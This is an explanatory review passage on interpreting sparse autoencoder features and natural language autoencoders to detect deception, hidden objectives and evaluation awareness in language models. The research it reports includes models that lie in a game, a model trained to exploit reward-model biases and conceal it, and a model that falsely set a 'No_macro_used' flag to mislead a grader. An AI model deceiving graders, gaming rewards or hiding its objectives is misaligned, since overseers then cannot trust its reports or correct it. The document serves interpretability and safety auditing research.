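| The interpreter's concepts | The labeler already had a concept of deception | Yes, for any name in words |

The explainer labeled feature 7214 without examples marked to show which scenes contained lies. It didn't need the model's visible behavior either, because the model was only reading novels. A feature's causes and effects can also be entirely inside the network, as when a feature in one layer activates a feature in the next.

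The argument therefore doesn't rule out finding a hidden aim before a model misbehaves, or without guessing in advance what the misbehavior will look like. But it means someone has to connect the feature to its causes or effects, using concepts that people or language models already have.

### Scoring a feature without words

Researchers can at least score a feature without putting its meaning into words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. In their main test, intruder detection, a judge (a person or a language model) sees five short passages. Four activate the feature at similar strengths, while the fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The score is the share of trials in which the judge finds the intruder, and guessing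 would succeed 20% of the time.

The two researchers judged 56 features from SAEs on SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. They found the intruder in 65% of trials on average, and in 78% when the passages came from the strongest activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the human scores. Another test, which takes less compute, checks whether a small embedding model places the activating passages close together. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.48.

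Intruder detection helps separate bad labels from bad features. If a feature scores well on it but its label predicts its activations badly, the feature probably has a pattern that the label doesn't describe. But a high score doesn't show what the pattern is. Anyone could pick out a recipe placed among four scenes in which an accused person lies, so feature 7214 would score very well. It would score equally well whether it tracked deception or accusations. The test still relies on texts that activate the feature.

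### Weights and geometry

A researcher with all of a model's weights can calculate when a feature fires on any text and what it changes afterward, without collecting examples. This is still a way of learning the feature's causes and effects, so it doesn't contradict the argument. The simplest case is vocabulary projection, which multiplies a feature's direction by the unembedding matrix. Reading the result still requires the tokenizer, the table that links token numbers to pieces of text. Without it, a researcher might learn that a feature promotes tokens 4,812 and 977 but not what text they represent, which is too little to name the feature.

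The geometry of a dictionary looks more promising, because rotation preserves the angles between features: (Rd_i) · (Rd_j) = d_i · d_j for any two of them. A researcher could hope to match the arrangement of the features to the way human concepts relate to each other, but would first need to label some of the features from inputs or outputs. In the same way, a table of distances between unnamed cities becomes useful once someone has identified a few of the cities.

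Closeness can also mislead, because features with similar meanings needn't be neighbors. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows two features about finding information whose directions have a cosine similarity of 0.002, which is almost exactly a right angle. Two features about lessons have a similarity of 0.090. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such pairs are.

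### Models that describe activations

A language model can also be given an activation and asked what it means. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this approach from 2024, Patchscopes and SelfIE. Both copy an activation from one run of a model into a second run whose prompt asks for a description, and the model's continuation is the answer. Neither needs training if both runs use the same model. A later method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), fine-tunes the describing model on questions and answers about activations.

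Activation oracles answer questions such as what language a text is in. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), training them requires activations whose content researchers already know something about, usually from the original text.

Getting a description from these models is closer to steering than to looking inside an activation. The researcher puts a vector into a running network and reads the text the network generates, so the description is one of the vector's effects.

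SAEVerbalizer comes closest to naming an SAE feature from its direction alone. Meng and colleagues take a feature's decoder direction v and add it to the activations h of a fixed prompt:

h′ = h + α n v / ‖v‖

Here n is the average length of the activation vectors at that position in the prompt, and α is usually 0.2. They then fine-tune the later layers so that the model outputs the feature's label. The model is given none of the texts that activate the feature.

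The training labels come from Neuronpedia, where explainers wrote them from top-activating examples. A version built on Gemma 3 27B was trained on 48,000 of these labels, then labeled features that weren't in its training data. A language model judged that the new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 52% of features in one random sample and 56% in another with stricter quality standards. Before training, agreement was 1% to 3%. After training, it was 81% for low-numbered features, which the training objective for these SAEs prioritizes, whereas the numbering in a standard SAE is arbitrary.

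This is an exception to the argument if the argument is about each feature separately. Researchers can name a feature without looking at its own inputs because the verbalizer has learned from thousands of other features which directions go with which texts. Training on 1,500 labels, from a dictionary of about 262,000 features, was enough to reach 36% and 41% agreement on the two random samples. But the verbalizer will also learn any mistakes the labels share. If explainers tended to write "deception" for features that track accusations, the verbalizer would do the same, and its agreement score would go up.

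Sometimes the verbalizer's label was more precise than Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia described one feature as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", whereas the verbalizer wrote "forever", the token that activates the feature most in every top example. Meng and colleagues had to read those examples to tell which label was more precise.

The 27B verbalizer was also applied to features from a model with 1 billion parameters, using a linear map between the two models' activations. Agreement on the first random sample was 18%, about the same as for a verbalizer trained on the smaller model's own labels. This method needed no labels for the smaller model's features, but fitting the map required running both models on the same text.

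### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A verbalizer is a language model, so it may describe its own knowledge instead of the activation. Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented people. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 3.1 8B on the facts and used it to describe activations from a copy that had never learned them. Descriptions based only on the activations should have been correct no more often than guesses. Depending on the method and the kind of fact, 12% to 50% of the answers were correct. Guessing explains some of this, because each kind of fact had at most ten possible values and the Patchscopes method was given an attempt at every layer, but the verbalizer could also draw on the facts it had learned.

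In another test, the facts were stored only in the model under study, and Patchscopes and LIT recovered none of them. For feature 7214, a verbalizer might therefore describe what scenes of marital deceit usually involve, whether or not the model under study represents any of it.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which learn to describe activations without feature labels or question-and-answer pairs. An NLA rebuilds an activation vector, as an SAE does, but it passes the vector through a written description instead of a list of feature activations. The description covers the whole activation at one token, not one feature. It works as follows:

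1. **Verbalizer.** This is a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert an activation h into a fixed prompt, in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and the verbalizer writes a description z of four or five short snippets.
2. **Reconstructor.** This is another copy, cut off after the layer that h came from. It reads z, and a learned linear map plus a constant turns its final activation into an estimate ĥ.
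3. **Warm start.** The untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in this form. The researchers therefore cut off texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which features of each text a language model would use to predict what comes next. They train the verbalizer to write these summaries from h, and the reconstructor to recover h from the summaries.
4. **Joint training.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning favors those that give a smaller error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression.
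5. **KL penalty.** As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, explain, this penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. It keeps the descriptions in readable English.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. The warm start alone usually gives 0.3 to 0.4. After joint training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

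### Where the words come from

An NLA might seem to refute the argument, since its training objective is to reconstruct activations and it still produces English. But the objective leaves the words as open as an SAE's objective leaves the numbering. Let π be a recoding of texts that can be undone, such as one that swaps "deception" and "sincerity" wherever they appear. Suppose that the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and that the reconstructor, which I will write as AR, learns to undo the swap. The estimate is then

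AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z)

so the error is the same as before. Reconstruction gives no reason to prefer the right word.

The KL penalty discourages the verbalizer from replacing "deception" with another word, because after the warm start it already gives "deception" a high probability for some activations. That preference comes from another language model's summaries of input texts, so an NLA's vocabulary still depends indirectly on inputs and on an interpreter's concepts. In early experiments without the warm start, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizers drifted into garbled text while reconstruction improved.

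In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found private codes of this kind in small models trained on template stories and marketplace scenes, where the truth of every claim is known. In all five standard training runs, the reconstructor came to rely on false wording. A separately trained reconstructor that read the same descriptions relied on that wording far less but still relied on the true claims, so the false wording was a convention between the original pair.

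Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of codes in the Claude NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. These tests would detect a code that depended on exact wording, but they could miss one in which an ordinary concept consistently stood for another. If "sincerity" stood for something else, for example, translating it into French would keep the concept and so preserve the code.

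### Editing the description of a rhyme

Better evidence comes from changing a description and observing the model. Lindsey and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model planned the word "rabbit" before writing the second line of a couplet. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave the same first line to Claude Opus 4.6, and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break also mentioned a rabbit.

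They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two vectors, and the difference between them, Δ, gave a steering direction. They added it to the model's activation at the line break:

h → h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

At an α of 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

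The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might just have promoted that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. Its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and Opus usually gave one even when the user asked for an odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. Odd answers became more common than under a random steering vector, although neither word belongs in a numerical answer. But the original behavior was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

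### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. They imagine a description that lists words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and also claims that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the list alone. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. If the replacement did change the score, the change would reflect how far the new words moved the vector, not whether they were true.

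Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results partly support this. When they deleted claims from descriptions one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference was noisy. False claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones, as Šekrst and Geld would expect if the score tracks closeness. All of these claims were about the input text, which anyone can check, and not about what the model was doing. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved.

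Dingeto tested the claims in another way, by changing one detail at a time in descriptions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The descriptions reconstructed activations well, scoring 0.84 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), but changing a claim made a detectable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims tested. The true share is probably higher, because a control test recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Correcting for that rate would give about 7.5%, which is still low. Paraphrasing the whole description did little harm, but masking its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

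The edited rhyme partly answers Šekrst and Geld, since the words in the description did predict how the model's behavior would change. They accept the result but point out that the evidence came from the steering, not from the reconstruction score. They also doubt that the experiment with even numbers revealed a belief about rewards, because a representation of the instructions in the prompt could respond to the same steering in the same way.

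Šekrst and Geld's objection is right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't rely on the score alone. They recommend reading NLA descriptions for recurring themes and checking the resulting hypotheses by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are least available for hidden objectives and strategic deception, where nobody has an independent record of the truth. They suggest using the rhyme experiment as a routine check. A researcher would edit the part of a description about what a state does and see whether the reconstructed vector moves. If the vector doesn't move, the score doesn't support that part of the description. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the original and edited reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the description predicts.

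Suppose an NLA described the husband's reply in one of feature 7214's scenes as "the model is concealing the truth". A researcher could change "concealing" to "revealing" and steer the model with the difference. If steering changed only whether the model judged the husband's statement true, the words would be about the character. If steering made a model trained to hide a fact reveal it, the description would have much better support.

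### Do verbalizers only rewrite nearby text?

A verbalizer could also produce a plausible description by recovering the text around an activation and commenting on it. Li and colleagues showed that this would be enough for some of the usual tests. On questions such as which currency a country uses, LIT averaged 64% when it read Llama's activations, and Llama averaged the same when it read only the text. Patchscopes averaged 38%. When Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from activations, answers based on the recovered text were about as accurate as LIT's on most of the tasks.

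NLAs are open to the same suspicion, because their warm start uses summaries of text and their descriptions sometimes quote the context. Many contexts are too long to copy in full, since the descriptions are under 500 tokens, but a summary of the text could still be mistaken for a description of the model's internal state.

The clearest evidence comes from tests on fine-tuned models. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied twelve models, each fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Each of four base models had three fine-tuned versions, one each for "moon", "ship" and "snow". The researchers used natural language autoencoders (NLAs) trained on the base models, without any further training, and gave the three versions of each base model identical prompts that contained none of the words. The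 NLAs' descriptions mentioned a model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of token positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same for all three versions, it can't explain the difference.

Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, removed the shared text more directly. They gave the same prompt to a fine-tuned model and its original, subtracted one activation from the other, and had the verbalizer describe the difference:

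Δ(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x)

Researchers first checked that a verbalizer could describe the result of adding and subtracting activations. For analogies like "man is to king as woman is to queen", they computed the activation for "king" minus that for "man" plus that for "woman". The descriptions named the missing fourth word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. A single SAE feature also contributes a vector to an activation, so a verbalizer might be able to describe that vector too, but the experiments covered only whole activations.

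Each of four base models had 20 secret-word models, and the differences revealed the secret word for most of them. The best token positions usually came before the user's message, so the method didn't need a prompt that mentioned secrets. The results for "book" and "song" were less convincing because the verbalizer often mentioned those words for other models too. Words about concealment, such as "hint" and "secret", also appeared in the descriptions, but mostly at different positions from the secret word. A reader could therefore learn the secret word from one description and learn from another that the model was hiding something, but neither description would connect the two.

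These results seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that verbalizers couldn't report facts that only the other model knew. However, the studies used different methods and different kinds of secrets. Training a model to hint constantly at "moon" probably affects many of its activations, whereas a fact about an invented person may be barely present in them. In a related test by Li and colleagues, even a linear probe trained on the activations recovered such facts only 18% to 38% of the time.

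Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an NLA trained on Qwen2.5-7B became unusable on a version of the model with extensive further training on computer code. They also compared methods on three models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. An agent used evidence from each method to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and its reports were graded from 1 to 5. Reports based on NLAs averaged 2.67, compared with 3.18 for activation oracles and 1.80 for an agent that could only question the models. The NLA descriptions tended to open with the genre and format of a text and mention the subject of the harmful advice only in passing.

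Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions contain information that a model has but doesn't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. With almost every wording of the question, the model did better when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the information. The descriptions expressed inferences that Qwen had made but couldn't readily state.

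They had less success using the descriptions to tell what had caused an error. Qwen answered multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option 30 times in a row and then marked a wrong one. When Qwen chose the wrong option, the researchers removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. Another language model then tried to work this out from the NLA's description alone. Its accuracy rose during the first 100 rounds of NLA training and then stopped improving, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help. On some other tests, including one about the methods Qwen used to solve math problems, longer training made the descriptions less useful even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt.

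## How have labels misled or supported claims about a model's goals?

Suppose that feature 7214 fires while a model is answering a user, and that someone who knows only its label, "deception", wants to know what this means. They might conclude any of the following:

- The text is about deception.
- The model represents that someone is deceiving someone else.
- The model is deceiving the user.
- The model aims to deceive the user.

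A model can read an encyclopedia article about perjury without representing any particular liar. If it reads a story about a husband who comes home late and lies about it, it may represent a liar, but it isn't deceiving anyone. A model that gives a user an answer it represents as false is deceiving the user, though perhaps only because a prompt told it to play a liar. A model that aims to deceive gives the answer because of what the user will then believe. We would expect it to abandon the lie once it could no longer fool anyone, and to try something else if the user grew suspicious.

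### What each claim needs

Lamsiyah and colleagues' survey grades the evidence for four kinds of claim about SAE features: how a feature is described, what it predicts, what part it plays in a mechanism, and whether it can be used to control the model. The survey has no separate category for claims about a model's goals. The table applies its standards to the four claims about deception.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
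|---|---|---|
| The text is about deception | The label fits the feature's top examples | The label predicts firing on new texts, including near misses, and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The model represents that someone is deceiving | The feature fires on stories about liars | The feature responds when an earlier fact turns the same words from true to false, and the model uses it to judge whether the character lied |
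| The model is deceiving | The feature fires during some known lies | On new data, the feature separates lies from honest answers and honest mistakes, and does so better than a simple baseline |
| The model aims to deceive | Steering the feature changes how often the model lies | Controlled interventions show that the feature helps to select the lie, and the model changes its tactics when the lie stops working |

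Even a successful intervention can point to the wrong mechanism. Lamsiyah and colleagues show this with a small example based on an argument by Makelov and colleagues (2024). Take a model with three activations and the output h₂ + h₃. On input A the activations are (2, 0, 1), and on input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the outputs are 1 and 0. A researcher suspects that the model uses the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, and copies A's component along v into the run on B:

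h′ = h_B + v vᵀ(h_A − h_B) = (1, 1, 0)

The output on B is now 1, the same as on A. The model's original outputs differed because of h₃, which the researcher never changed, yet the experiment seems to confirm that the model uses v. The edit took a signal from h₁ and wrote it into h₂, creating a route that the model doesn't normally use. Changing h₁ and h₂ separately would reveal the mistake, because h₁ has no effect on the output and h₂ is 0 on both inputs.

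A researcher who swapped feature 7214's activation between two versions of the husband's story could be misled in the same way. The swap might change the model's answer from "true" to "false" through a pathway that the model never uses when it processes the story without intervention.

### Lies without the "deception" features

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested feature labels on lies that models told. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to secret teams. They gave each model an invented transcript of a game in its sixth round and told it that it was the hidden leader of the Fascist team. The other players demanded to know its team, and telling the truth would probably lose it the game. The rules banned lying, but nothing enforced the ban, and the next president could pardon a player who lied.

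All 38 models lied at least once, but each played only 2 to 30 times, so this doesn't show how often they lie. A model that lied 5% of the time would have a 79% chance of lying at least once in 30 games. The game gave the models a goal and a reason to lie, so the lies aren't evidence of a goal the models had before the game. The lies are still useful for testing labels, which requires a false statement from a model whose prompt contains the truth.

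DeLeeuw and colleagues then examined SAE features from Gemma Scope. Features labeled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not activate during most of the lies. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions activated reliably.

The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B in a version of the game with teams of snails and slugs, using more than 100 features with labels related to deception. The model was secretly the Slugmaster, but it kept claiming to be a snail even when they turned these features down as far as the software allowed. Turning up a feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" didn't stop the lying either. They could stop the model from mentioning bananas by adjusting a banana feature, so the steering software worked for some concepts.

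A lie detector built from these labels would have missed most of the lies. The labels may still describe text accurately. "I am a Liberal" contains nothing about deceit, so a feature for the topic of deception could reasonably stay inactive on it. The secrecy feature could have activated because the game is about secret teams, whether or not the player lied. Comparing its activations with those from an honest player in the same game would help to settle that.

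The steering result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the features seldom fired during the lies, so turning them down removed little. The experiment suggests these features weren't producing the lies, but other features might have been.

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found it but didn't make it, or refused. Plots of SAE activations clearly separated the trades from the refusals. DeLeeuw and colleagues conclude that unlabeled activations can carry information that labels miss.

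However, this search was no longer unsupervised, because someone had first sorted the responses by behavior. In an SAE for the smaller 8B model, the features that best separated the groups did have labels, including "Financial trading transactions" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These features may only track trades and order forms, and making an illegal trade is different from lying about it. With about 65,000 features and only 149 prompts, some features would also separate the groups by chance, so the result needs a test on new prompts.

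### Steering a model to reveal a secret

Lim, Leow and Chia had much more success with steering in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026). A transcoder is like an SAE but uses sparse features to predict the output of part of a layer from its input. Because it approximates that part's computation, researchers can trace how features influence later ones and draw the connections as an attribution graph.

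Lim and colleagues studied Qwen3-4B, a small chat model, using 100 prompts. A typical prompt contained a random string, a statement that the string "needs to stay hidden", and a request for the string. The researchers counted a response as deceptive if it withheld the string.

The researchers started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the attribution graph, followed the connections toward the output, and noted features with labels about negation, concealment or secrecy. They then steered these features and kept those that flipped a response from withholding the string to revealing it, or the reverse. This left 112 features, and they selected the ten that appeared in the most prompts.

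Two of the ten, labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", fed into the others far more often than the rest did. Lim and colleagues compared this pair with all 28 pairs they could form from the other eight features:

| Steering | Change counted | Chosen pair | Average of the 28 control pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down | Withholding to revealing | 100% | 45.8% |
| Up | Revealing to withholding | 17.3% | 3.7% |

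They report p-values below 0.001 for both differences. With 28 control pairs, ranking the chosen pair among them can't give a p-value below 1/29 (about 0.03), so the smaller values must depend on further assumptions. The differences are still large, and the controls were demanding because every control feature had already flipped at least one response.

The steering was also very strong. Steering down changed a feature's activation from x to x − 5x = −4x, but a feature that can only be zero or positive never becomes negative without steering. Steering all ten features up made half of the withholding responses reveal the string, although the labels suggested it would increase secrecy. The features clearly influence whether the model reveals the string, but the labels predict the effect well in only one direction.

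The larger problem is the word "deception". A model that answers "I can't share that" is openly keeping a secret, as instructed. The study gives good evidence that features about confidentiality affect whether Qwen keeps a secret when told to, but it doesn't test whether those features matter when a model lies.

The two studies are compatible. Lim and colleagues put the idea of secrecy into every prompt and searched for features with matching labels and visible effects. DeLeeuw and colleagues took features with promising labels and tried them on a different behavior.

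### The "toxic persona" feature

Researchers can avoid relying on a feature's label by choosing the feature for its effect and naming it afterward. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow kind of bad example makes it misbehave more broadly. Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o sometimes gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect with incorrect advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects.

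They used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the activations of GPT-4o's base model, and searched it as follows:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to draw out malicious answers.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activation rose after fine-tuning, and keep the top 1,000.
3. Steer the original model with each of these, and keep the 40 that produce the most malicious answers.
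4. Adjust the steering strength for each so that no more than 10% of the answers are incoherent, and keep the ten with the strongest effects.

Wang and colleagues named the features only afterward, by reading top-activating examples themselves and with OpenAI's o3 model. Feature 10, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had the strongest effect. In web text, it fired most on quotes from morally questionable people, such as wartime airmen joking about shelling mansions. In chat logs, it fired most on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

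The word "toxic" in the label came from the top examples, but "persona" needed more support. Some jailbreaks ask the model to play a character with no morals, while others use different tricks, such as presenting a harmful request as historical research. Wang and colleagues collected 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and used another model to pick out the jailbreaks that described a transgressive character. The feature activated more strongly on a random prompt from this group than on a random ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and more strongly than on a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time.

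Lamsiyah and colleagues ask for this sort of near-miss test. Every character in the comparison was transgressive, so the test could go further. If a prompt to play a cheerful pirate also activated the feature, "persona" alone would be the better name.

Steering further supported the feature's name. When Wang and colleagues increased the feature's activation in the original GPT-4o, it answered like a comic villain, and one response included a wish for control over everyone's lives. Decreasing the activation in the fine-tuned models made malicious answers less common. The feature's average activation also separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

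In some experiments the feature gave an early warning. Its activation rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the models gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions until the bad share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a model trained to cheat on programming problems, which scored zero for malicious answers on the same questions but had become more deceptive in other tests.

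The feature doesn't detect all malicious behavior, though. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on human-written text, which also sometimes gave malicious answers. Many of those answers were garbled, and Wang and colleagues suspect they had a different cause.

Someone looking for dangerous features by label would have found the toxic persona feature but missed some of the others with the strongest effects. The top ten include features named "understatement", "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration". *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also ranks features by how much their activation changes, but the researchers then choose among the top 200 by hand, giving priority to labels about jailbreaks, harmful content, deception or mockery. This search could miss features like those three, because a person choosing by label is likely to discard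 an unexpected feature even if the ranking includes it.

Wang and colleagues also started from a known problem and chose their 44 questions to reveal it. To see how much this affected the results, they repeated the ranking with only the fine-tuning data. Both models read the same 100 examples from each dataset, so differences in the text couldn't explain a difference in activation. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th of 2.1 million, and three features related to sarcasm ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so someone reading labels from the top of the list would have reached all four fairly quickly. But two of the ten features were not in the top 1,000. Without a known behavior to measure, a researcher also couldn't have used steering to find out which features mattered.

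A feature's label can depend heavily on the corpus used to produce it. OpenAI's later study *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines features that became less active after the same fine-tuning. Working from web documents, GPT-5 described the feature whose activity fell most as "instructional explanatory content". In chat logs, the feature fired most strongly on the token that opens each of the assistant's messages, and OpenAI renamed it the "assistant persona" feature. Increasing its activation reduced malicious answers to below 1% in all the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent.

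All this is strong evidence that the toxic persona feature helps cause malicious answers, but much weaker evidence about the model's aims. A model that writes like a villain may be continuing a familiar kind of character from one answer to the next, without working toward anything the character wants. Wang and colleagues describe the feature as representing a simulated character with consistent traits, which fits this explanation.

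### Auditing a model with a hidden objective

The best way to test a method for finding hidden aims is to use a model whose aim is known to the testers but not to the searchers. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper that listed 52 biases of reward models (the models that score answers during training), such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide what it was doing.

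An auditor succeeds by showing that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. In earlier work, auditing agents could do this with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data lacked the invented documents. If a feature's top-activating examples come from documents that describe the hidden objective, the SAE may mainly be helping the auditor find those documents, and an auditor of a real model might have none to find.

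Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a new SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on general text only, and gave both to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The SAE revealed individual habits, such as a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not their common cause, and it didn't reliably raise the agent's success rate. The label "chocolate in recipes" was accurate, but a person who read only that label would have had no reason to suspect an objective.

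Agents with the NLA could find the common cause without seeing any training data. An agent typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". These phrases appeared most often at the token that opens the assistant's message.

The NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had also learned about the invented paper and could have been describing its own knowledge. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which is some evidence against this explanation, because what the verbalizer learned in the model's training wasn't enough to produce the phrases. An auditor who chose that later layer would also have missed the objective.

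To succeed in this audit, auditors also needed only evidence of what the model knew. We know the model has the objective because researchers trained the model to have it. If an auditor found the same phrases in an ordinary model, the phrases would show that the model associates its behavior with reward-model errors. The auditor would still have to test whether the model acts in order to exploit those errors, for example by changing its beliefs about which answers a reward model prefers.

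Researchers at Anthropic later rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 70B and released it. They found that a feature related to reinforcement learning, from an SAE for the original Llama model, was active when the rebuilt model exploited the biases. They were unsure whether this would have helped an audit, because nobody had searched for the objective without already knowing it. Someone who knows the objective can more easily pick out a label like "reinforcement learning" from the labels of the many other features active at the same time.

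A LessWrong post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compares features on 3,573 pairs of responses from the data for this rebuilt model. In each pair, one response hides the objective and the other admits it. The two responses use different words, so a feature that separates them could be tracking the wording of confessions. To show that a feature tracks concealment, a researcher would also need to test it on honest denials from a model with no hidden objective.

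### What NLAs reported about Claude

NLA descriptions can refer explicitly to deception, which makes it easy to read too much into them. In one test of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked for the answer to an arithmetic problem and gave the model a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA's descriptions included references to deception.

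Those references appeared only at the token where Opus gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that Opus had registered a discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active before the tool returned anything, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. Opus had apparently worked out the sum itself and used that answer.

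A case from Claude Mythos Preview looks more like deception. During training, the model had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script that set "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's descriptions presented the line as a way to mislead a grader. Reading the script is enough to show that the line is false, but it can't confirm that purpose. A researcher could test it by telling the model that nobody will grade the script and checking whether the false line disappears.

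The most thorough checks concern evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. In one safety test, Opus learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In the example Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show, Opus declined and never mentioned a test, but an NLA description included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

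To measure this across many conversations, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each one and had a language model grade the descriptions for those tokens. They counted a conversation as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions was graded as aware. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand, and the language model's grades matched theirs 97% of the time.

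They then made three checks:

1. **Tests and ordinary use.** The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. In ordinary programming sessions, it flagged 2 of 50.
2. **Steering.** They built a steering direction by comparing activations on a prompt that told the model it was being tested with those on a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the measure.
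3. **Realistic rewrites.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary requests. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The percentages don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. They are also sensitive to rare errors, because one flagged description in 50 is enough for a conversation to count as aware. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, independently, about 5% of conversations would be miscounted as aware. The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the share of responses in which Opus openly mentioned a test, because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

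Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they dispute what it represents. Test prompts often look artificial and follow the format of well-known benchmarks. A state that tracked either property would also be more common in tests and fade as the prompts became more realistic, so the checks would give the same results even if the model had no belief about being tested.

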